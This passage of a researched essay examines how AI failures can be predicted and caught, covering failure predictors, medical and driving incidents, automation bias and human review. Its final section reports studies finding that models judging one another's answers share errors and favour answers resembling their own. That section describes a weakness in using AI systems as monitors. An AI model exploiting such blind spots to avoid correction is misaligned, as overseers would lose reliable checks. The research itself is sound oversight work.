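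| Questions used for testing | ADeLe | Trained language model | Average word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks absent from training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks absent from training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. On familiar tasks, ADeLe did as well as the trained language model. The language model took 300 hours to train on one graphics processor, while ADeLe's predictor took four seconds on an ordinary computer chip. ADeLe's advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. The predictor based on word meanings did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, probably because it had learned which topics the models did well on in the old ones.

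ADeLe's probabilities were also off by only about 1 percentage point on average on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. Its predictions worsened more on new benchmarks for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason this way, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think the main reason for the declines is that their questions covered too few combinations of demands and too few of the questions were very hard. A larger collection might improve the predictions, but they didn't test that.

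These results can sound better than they are. Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, reports that predictions were about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 version of the paper, GPT-4o's 0.88 is an AUROC on familiar tasks. AUROC measures how well a predictor separates successes from failures, which accuracy alone does not show. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would be 71% accurate without identifying any failures.

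### Declining the questions a model will probably fail

Even an imperfect predictor is useful if people can pass risky questions to someone else. Suppose a company receives 1,000 questions and its model would answer 800 of them correctly. A failure predictor sorts the questions into three groups:

| Predicted chance of a right answer | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 500 | 480 | 20 |
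| 80% | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 |

If the model answers every question, 20% of its answers are wrong. If the company gives the 200 riskiest questions to a person instead, the model makes 80 errors in 800 answers, or 10%. Giving the person 200 random questions would leave the model's error rate at 20%. If the model answers only the safest 500, its error rate is 4%.

By keeping only the safest group, the company avoids 180 errors but also gives up 320 right answers. It also can't get the error rate much below 4% with this predictor, which can't separate the 20 errors in the safest group from the 480 right answers. A company that could tolerate errors in only 1% of answers couldn't use the model, even though the predictor is a good one, with an AUROC of 0.825, between ADeLe's averages for familiar tasks and new ones.

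Pacchiardi and colleagues built PredictaBoard to measure this trade-off. They calculate the largest share of questions a model can answer without exceeding an error rate the user can tolerate. A less accurate model can score higher if its failures are easier to predict. They give the example of two self-driving systems. One recognises pedestrians reliably by day but often misses them at night, so the driver knows when to take over. The other misses fewer pedestrians overall, but at random, so the driver can't predict when it will fail.

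The researchers tested 41 language models, each with 12 simple failure predictors that saw only the question's text. Most predictors were about as good as guessing, and the best had an AUROC of nearly 0.7. When the researchers allowed errors in 20% of answers, the best pairs of model and predictor could still answer a good share of the questions. That share dropped sharply at a 10% limit, and below 5% it was close to zero for every pair. Predictors did even worse on a benchmark they weren't trained on.

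ADeLe's much better scores may be partly due to its mix of questions, which come from 20 benchmarks ranging from easy to very hard. A predictor can do well on such a mix partly by telling hard tasks from easy ones. PredictaBoard's main test used a single benchmark, so the predictor had to separate failures from successes among more similar questions. That test is closer to the situation of a company whose customers all want help with the same kind of problem.

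The predictors in PredictaBoard were also only baselines for others to improve on. They did not use the model's internal activity, although the benchmark allows predictors to do so. Researchers have had some success with other approaches, including small language models that predict the results of larger ones on certain tasks.

### Asking the model

A model can rate its own chances of success, so some warnings of failure need no separate predictor. Many researchers have asked models how confident they are, and found that the models tend to be overconfident. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, answer questions from 38 tasks. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, as well as the effort the question took, its ability and four other qualities, from 1 to 10.

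Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted errors better than confidence did. The best rating for each model had an AUROC about 7 to 10 points higher than confidence alone. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the researchers chose the best rating after seeing the results. Effort was most informative on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability worked better on mainly factual tasks. Errors on factual tasks were also generally easier to predict.

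A model could give a question a high effort rating because it learned from its training text that such questions tend to be hard, rather than because it observed its own workings. The ratings are useful either way, but if they only reflect how hard that kind of question usually is, they won't reveal a failure on a question that looks easy.

In a second experiment, models considered hard questions before answering and could decline them. Claude was right on 28.2% of the questions when it had to answer them all, and on 41.5% of those it chose to answer after rating its confidence, effort and ability. DeepSeek V3.2 improved from 38.2% to 53.4%, but Gemini hardly changed, going from 52.4% to 53.2%. Gemini's ratings contained useful information, but it rarely declined a question even when its ratings were poor.

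Self-assessment helped, but Claude was still wrong on more than half of the questions it did not decline. A user who assumed it was reliable whenever it answered would have been misled. A developer could do better by collecting the ratings and setting her own threshold for declining, especially for a model like Gemini.

### When the questions change

A trained predictor can anticipate these failures on questions like those it has learned from. ADeLe does this without access to a model's internals, so people can get a useful warning even when the model is opaque. Its scales rate questions on demands that people understand, such as reasoning and specialised knowledge, so many failures follow patterns that people can describe. But few users could weigh 18 demands at once and remember how a model had done on thousands of earlier questions.

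The argument that failures are hard to predict is stronger for questions unlike those the predictor was trained on. Suppose the company in the example gets 100 extra questions of a new kind. They look simple, so the predictor puts them in the safest group, but the model gets half of them wrong. The model now answers 600 questions and makes 70 errors, which raises its error rate from 4% to 11.7%. The company would learn of the problem only by checking answers, because nothing in the predictor's output would reveal it.

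A predictor may also miss failures on familiar kinds of questions. In Humanity's First Exam, models often failed one of four prompts that required the same reasoning. ADeLe would probably score those prompts almost identically, so its predictor would give each about the same chance of success. If it estimated 75% for each, it would be accurate on average but wouldn't help identify the prompt that the model fails.

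Each model also needs its own record of successes and failures. When a developer releases a new version, the old record may no longer apply. A better model also makes fewer errors, so collecting them takes longer. Predictors that share information between models reduce this work but don't remove it.

Predictors might be most useful where people are likely to be wrong about a model. Vafa and colleagues found that a program can anticipate when people will change their expectations, and ADeLe can estimate whether the model will succeed. A developer could combine the two to warn users about questions they would expect the model to get right but that it will probably get wrong. These warnings would be rarer than warnings about every risky question, so users might be less likely to ignore them. They would still depend on someone noticing when users start asking about something new.

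## Failures observed in medicine and driving

A failure predictor learns from past failures, so it matters how AI systems built for real tasks have failed. Investigators have studied some failures in medicine and driving closely enough to establish what the system did and often why. Opacity and unfamiliar representations explain only some of these failures. Others came from gaps in the data or from design decisions that an engineer could have read and questioned.

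### A pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. The researchers nevertheless decided not to use the networks on patients.

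*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains the decision. The project was also testing a program that learned readable rules, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to a later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked doctors about this at its next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the model might have sent patients with asthma home instead of giving them this care.

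More testing on the same kind of data would not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care, so the model's low risk predictions for them were accurate. Testing at another hospital with the same treatment policy would have produced the same result. The predictions would have become wrong only once doctors acted on them, because using the model would have caused the distribution shift.

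Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one weight. The team could also have repaired the networks' handling of asthma, for instance by retraining them without asthma patients, but it rejected the networks because it could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for example, might have received unusually aggressive treatment too, which could have made pregnancy look protective.

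Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate score for each fact:

log odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

β₀ sets the average risk, and each f is a curve a doctor can look at. The full model also has some terms for pairs of facts. Average log odds of about −2.2 correspond to a 10% risk of death, and a fact that adds 1 to the log odds raises the risk to about 23%. The model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The earlier networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model lost little or no accuracy.

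The asthma pattern appeared again, and the curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had not recognised these two other patterns as a problem. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

This failure occurred because the data did not show what would have happened to asthma patients without intensive care. Asthma is an ordinary medical category, so the model could go wrong without an unfamiliar representation. But its opacity would have hidden the mistake if somebody had not also been training a less accurate, readable model on the same data. That model let the team find the mistake before any patient was at risk.

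### X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

Chest X-ray classifiers provide better evidence of machines using cues that people ignore. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

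Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of those from the NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai patient as higher risk than every NIH patient would have scored 0.861. A network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the images from each source. It often used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source.

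The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is slightly misleading, because the 0.931 was inflated by the model's ability to tell the training hospitals apart. On X-rays from just one training hospital at a time, the same model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so it did no worse in Indiana. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers drew 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH and varied the share with pneumonia in each group. When 5% of both groups had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on patients from those institutions and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai group and 0.1% of the NIH group had it, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The imbalance made the network look much better when tested on patients from the same institutions, even though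 it performed worse elsewhere.

A statistician might have predicted that mixing hospitals with such different rates of disease would cause trouble, but the particular cues were harder to foresee. Networks could also identify, without error, whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department. The two areas used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with its colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

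During the pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). The X-rays of infected patients came from scientific publications and websites, and the other X-rays came from one American hospital, so the networks could use any difference between the sources to predict the diagnosis. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

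Heat maps suggested that the networks were using text markers and the position of patients' shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by editing the images. In one test, they swapped the text markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The swap multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the uninfected patient and divided them by almost 300 for the infected one.

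The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in a second data set because all its X-rays came from one region of Spain, but networks trained on it also did badly elsewhere. Better data can still help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

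Testing at another hospital may also fail to reveal a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues point out that networks can recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from hospitals not used in training. If more men than women were infected at both hospitals, a network could use sex as a clue and keep some accuracy without detecting any disease.

The failures of these classifiers closely fit the argument about unfamiliar representations, but the training data also contributed. An image's source predicted its diagnosis well in those data, and the networks identified the source from details that a radiologist would ignore. The evidence comes from experiments rather than harm to patients. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was probably rare or nonexistent, though at least one had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research.

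Some newer models do well on outside data, so a large drop in accuracy is not inevitable. The network in *Ensemble localized patch residual convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection*, published in 2026, was trained on X-rays from a medical centre in Guangzhou and was 93% accurate on a separate public collection. This is weak evidence about hospital use because the network is a research model and the score doesn't show which cues it used.

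### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Path it predicted |
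|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

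The sensors detected her in time, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her steady movement across the road. It assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of travelling along their lane, and treated anything classified as "other" as stationary. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could have predicted the crossing from her movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

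The system identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. When the delay ended, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, and in that situation the system was designed only to give an alert and slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

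Under Uber's limits on braking, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour. At that speed it covered 42 metres in roughly 2.1 seconds, so a correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact might still have prevented the crash. According to Fortune (2019), Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, their operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company trained operators for this hazard. It relied on the operator to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which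 might have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

The failure was mainly an engineering omission. The changing classifications may mean that a person pushing a bicycle did not fit any of the system's categories well, but the investigation doesn't establish what caused them. By design, the system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, did not assign her a goal of crossing, and delayed braking. Engineers could have foreseen the danger without interpreting a neural network, by asking what would happen if the classification kept changing.

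### Driverless taxis in a power cut

More recent incidents involved Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars froze mid-journey and disrupted traffic (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

The cars could handle dark traffic lights. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car would sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was making the safest choice. With so many lights out at once, these requests piled up, and cars blocked the road while they waited. The company eventually suspended the service.

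If, for example, remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute, and 300 cars are waiting after 15 minutes. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, some stalled cars were blocking others, so staff may have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

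The failure resulted from how Waymo organised its fleet, so it is another engineering omission rather than a sign that the cars represented the world differently from people. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution. They had worked in smaller power cuts, but that was a poor guide to how a larger fleet would cope with a larger one. Human drivers also cause jams when traffic lights fail, but Waymo's cars all relied on the same small group of people to answer their requests.

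### Driverless taxis and school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. By December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

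In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated all the affected vehicles. Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

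One incident shows how hard it can be to say which part of a system failed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo approached a school bus in Austin on 12 January. It was the first vehicle to stop, and then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

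The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. In this case, the car stopped correctly and asked the right question, but a person gave the wrong answer. The defect that NHTSA is examining could also cause cars to pass a bus after slowing or stopping, which a simple failure to detect buses would not explain. Until investigators publish more, the incidents can't be counted as evidence for or against unfamiliar representations as a cause.

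Other driverless car accidents happen in situations that any driver could have predicted would be dangerous. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* describes a student who hurried into the road between two cars in a queue near an elementary school. A Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but still hit her.

### What incident reports leave out

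These cases are not a fair sample of AI failures. NHTSA's first investigation into Waymo and school buses began with a single news report about a car in Atlanta, and the document that opened it lists no reports from the manufacturer. The bus in the January incident carried cameras designed to film drivers who fail to stop. An equally serious mistake at a junction without cameras might go unnoticed.

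The sample is also biased towards failures that someone could explain. Investigators could describe what the Uber software did because it recorded every classification, and Caruana's team could read its model's curves. Failures caused by a combination of features that nobody can name are more likely to go unexplained or be put down to bad luck. So the large share of engineering omissions among these cases doesn't show that such omissions cause most failures.

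Incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how often a failure could have occurred. Waymo cars' 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses in Austin would be a failure rate of 1.9% if the cars met 1,000 such buses, but about 0.1% if they met 20,000. One Waymo car and five ordinary passenger vehicles illegally passed the bus on 12 January, but this doesn't give a failure rate for human drivers, because nobody has reported how many of them stopped correctly at other buses.

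Hindsight makes causes look more obvious than they were. Once explained, the asthma rule seems like something any doctor should have expected, yet the researchers on the original project did not recognise similar patterns for lung disease and chest pain. Evidence from before a failure is a better guide to what people could have foreseen. Uber's operator training shows that the company knew people crossed the road away from crosswalks. DeGrave and colleagues recorded that they had expected fewer shortcuts in X-rays from a single region, and were wrong. The Uber crash was therefore foreseeable in a way that the failure of the Spanish X-ray models was not, at least to the people who built them.

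### Strange failures and crash rates

A system can fail in strange ways and still fail less often than people do. The NTSB testified to the US Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, and it linked most of these deaths directly to human error. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year, so roughly 1.1 people died per 100 million miles.

Waymo reported in December 2025 that its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver and said it was improving road safety, but it gave no crash rates in that statement. Deaths are too rare for that distance to show whether the cars are safer than human drivers. Even if a fleet had driven 100 million miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence limit on its death rate would be about 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human average. It would need to drive more than 260 million miles without a death to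 show with the same confidence that its death rate was below that average.

Crashes that injure someone are far more common than fatal ones, so they allow a useful comparison between driverless cars and human drivers much sooner. But the comparison has to cover similar driving. The national average for human drivers includes motorways, country roads and bad weather, while a driverless taxi service chooses where and when it operates. People also leave many minor collisions unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

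Suppose that, over the same distance on the same roads, human drivers would injure 100 people and a driverless fleet would injure 40, ten of them in ways that no human driver would. The fleet would prevent 60 injuries overall, but the ten strange ones would probably receive most of the attention. It would be wrong to ban the fleet just because those injuries are baffling.

The overall rate would be much less useful to a school district. If the ten strange accidents all happened beside stopped buses, the fleet could be safer than human drivers across the city but more dangerous to children getting on and off the bus. Every car runs much the same software, so the whole fleet would have the defect at once. A repair would reach every car too, but the district would need the failure rate at stopped buses to know whether it had worked.

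## Oversight and deployment where errors are costly

Organisations that use AI for important decisions often have people check its output. They can rarely check everything, so they tend to pick the cases that look hard. This works only if the model errs mostly on those cases, that is, if its difficulty concordance is high.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 cases. Reviewers check the 20,000 cases that look hardest to them and catch every error in them. If 80% of the errors are in those cases, the reviewers miss 200. If errors are unrelated to how hard a case looks, they miss about 800.

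| Share of errors among the hardest-looking 20,000 cases | Errors caught | Errors that slip through | Error rate in unchecked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 200 | 0.25% |
| 20% (unrelated to difficulty) | 200 | 800 | 1% |
| 10% | 100 | 900 | 1.1% |

When errors are unrelated to difficulty, reviewers would do just as well picking cases at random, and would have to check 80,000 cases to let only 200 errors through. Picking cases at random would be better in the last row, which may be realistic for some visual tasks, because the models in Humanity's First Exam were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy.

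The reviewers' own results can mislead them. In the last row, they find 100 errors in 20,000 cases, a rate of 0.5%, and might conclude that the model has half its true error rate. They could guard against this by spending a tenth of their time on easy-looking cases chosen at random. In those 2,000 checks, they would find about five errors in the first row and 20 or more in the others. They could then change how they choose cases, for instance by using a failure predictor.

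Breast screening offers a real parallel, although there a program does the sorting. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a program that gives mammograms a score of up to 10. The newer version gave a 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older one. But it gave a 10 to only 44.5% of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A clinic that rechecked only the scans scored 10 would therefore recheck nearly all the cancers that radiologists already find, but fewer than half of the interval cancers. Some interval cancers probably grew after the scan, so even a perfect program could not flag them all.

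### Automation bias

Real reviewers miss some of the errors in front of them, partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis. If the reviewers in the example caught only 45% of the errors in front of them, 640 errors would go uncaught in the first row of the table and 910 in the second.

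Teaching people about AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Because only half of their cases came with flawed advice, the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points.

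Errors in a good system are much rarer than planted errors. This may make them harder to catch, because a reviewer who has seen 99 correct outputs has little reason to doubt the next one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes another experiment, in which recruiters with a high-quality AI system read applications less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

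None of these experiments compared familiar kinds of error with strange ones, so they don't show that errors unlike a person's are harder to catch. An answer that looks plausible but rests on an irrelevant cue is more worrying than a bizarre one, which may be easy to spot. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. It also notes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

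Relying on a system may also erode the skill people need to check it. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

### Whether people and AI do better together

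A human reviewer is worth having if the reviewer and the system together do better than the system alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, or about half the typical spread between scores. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

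The team had found the same pattern for mostly older systems in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People working with AI outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In an extreme example from a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 74% on difficult diagnoses without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

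There is little evidence that human reviewers improve results in unfamiliar conditions, where models are most likely to fail. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment on three tasks in which human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone on examples unlike its training data.

These averages undermine the assumption that adding a person automatically makes an AI system safer, but they don't justify removing the reviewer. Most of the experiments measure overall performance, which hardly changes if a person prevents one disaster and introduces a few trivial mistakes. The results also varied widely between experiments, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*, with only small human checks.

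How people and the system divide the work seems to matter. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when each handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation across different experiments. The best example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI program decided whether a scan needed one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the program and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

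### Keeping a system within its operating range

If people can't foresee how a system will behave in new conditions, they can limit it to conditions in which someone has tested it. Sánchez describes a system that looks only for diabetic damage to the retina, without a specialist checking the result. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy patients. By contrast, hospitals were already using a model for predicting sepsis when outside researchers measured its AUROC at 0.63, not far above guessing.

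An AI system that performs well at one site may not perform well at the next. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, found an average AUROC of about 0.89, but estimated a plausible range of 0.73 to 0.96 for a new programme. Neither the year nor the design of the studies explained the spread, so the review recommends that each programme test a system locally.

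Local testing takes many patients when the condition is rare. Radiologists in the MASAI control group found about five cancers per 1,000 women, so a clinic would need to screen about 20,000 women to find 100 cancers. If the program detected 80 of them, its true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

A clinic also has to notice when it is using a model outside the range in which it was tested. Software can easily refuse a scan from an untested camera or from a patient outside the tested ages, but changes that nobody records are harder to detect. Some detectors compare each new input with the training data, but if they use the model's own representation, they may miss the differences that the model ignores and give false reassurance. For example, a classifier that relies on background represents a cow on sand much as it represents an ordinary photograph of a camel, so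 a detector built on that representation would not flag the cow as unusual.

### Staged release and monitoring

Developers can also limit the damage from failures they did not foresee. They might first run a system alongside the existing process without using its decisions, then let it act on a small share of cases, and expand its use only if the results remain good. The first stage can't reveal failures that would appear only once the system's decisions took effect, such as the pneumonia model's misjudgement of asthma patients.

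Suppose an unknown context makes a system fail once in 10,000 cases. A service handles a million cases a day, and its engineers need two weeks to recognise and fix the problem. A full release would lead to 1,400 failures in that time, and a release to 1% of users would lead to 14. The real reduction would be smaller, because engineers who see one failure a day will probably take longer to find the pattern than engineers who see a hundred.

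Monitoring works best when errors are found quickly. The MASAI researchers checked safety after the first 80,033 women and found no sign of harm. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. But it takes about two years to learn which cancers a screening round missed. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the results for interval cancers appeared in January 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of the program, which is now at version 2.1, so clinics that install the newer version rely partly on evidence about the older one.

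### Models built to be readable

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should avoid opaque models when mistakes are serious. She objects to the common practice of building an opaque model and explaining it later, because the explanations may not match what the model computes. A readable model needs no separate explanation, so people can check it for dangerous rules before anyone is hurt, as doctors did with the pneumonia model.

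The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, so patients would be worse off. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, replies that developers should always aim for a readable model as accurate as the opaque one, and that most don't try. This reply is convincing for data such as age, heart rate and medical history, where each number already means something to a doctor. It is much less convincing for text, or for images, where nobody could learn much from a separate curve for each of a million pixels.

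*Concept-based models* are an attempt to bring readability to images. For a knee X-ray, one part of the model estimates features that a doctor would look for, such as the width of the joint space, and a second part uses these to grade the disease. Training minimises a sum of two penalties:

penalty for a wrong grade + λ × penalty for wrong concepts

The number λ sets how much weight the concepts get. A doctor who sees that the model's value for the joint space is wrong can correct it, and the grade will change accordingly.

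*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes several reasons why the concepts may not mean what their labels suggest. The value for "joint space" can carry other information that helps with the grade, a problem known as *concept leakage*. When researchers covered the part of a picture that showed a concept, some models still reported a value for it. Attackers can also change the reported concepts without changing the final answer. None of the ten designs the survey compares solves all the problems it lists, and the most controllable designs need people to label every concept in the training data.

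Leakage is particularly troublesome here because it puts a human label on a representation that isn't human. A doctor who believes the label would be more confident in predicting the model's errors, but no more accurate. AligNet moves a model's whole representation closer to people's without having to name concepts, but it doesn't let anyone read the reasons for the model's outputs.

Readable models are the obvious choice where they can be as accurate as opaque ones, as they often can when the data is a table of meaningful facts. For scans, driving and open-ended text, organisations mostly have to choose between opaque systems and people.

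### A second system as a check

A second AI system can check far more cases than people can. Suppose the two systems answer the same 100,000 questions, each with four possible answers, and each system makes 1,000 errors. A person examines every case on which they disagree. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about ten cases, and the person would miss only the three or so on which they gave the same wrong answer.

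Different models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates the effect, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would also tend to pick them.

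Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Using a version of error consistency that also accounts for which wrong answers models choose, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also had models grade each other's answers without an answer key. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across all nine graders, models gave higher marks to those whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

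Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. If the trend has continued, today's best models make more of the same mistakes as each other than those models did, and a developer can't avoid this just by buying the second system from a different company.

Even so, a second system can be useful without fully independent errors. Suppose it fails on 400 of the first system's 1,000 errors and gives the same wrong answer on 240 of those 400. Those 240 errors go undetected, and the person has to examine 1,360 disagreements. The reviewers who relied on apparent difficulty examined 20,000 cases and, if errors were unrelated to difficulty, missed 800. The 240 errors would be hard to find, though, because the two systems would agree on each of them.

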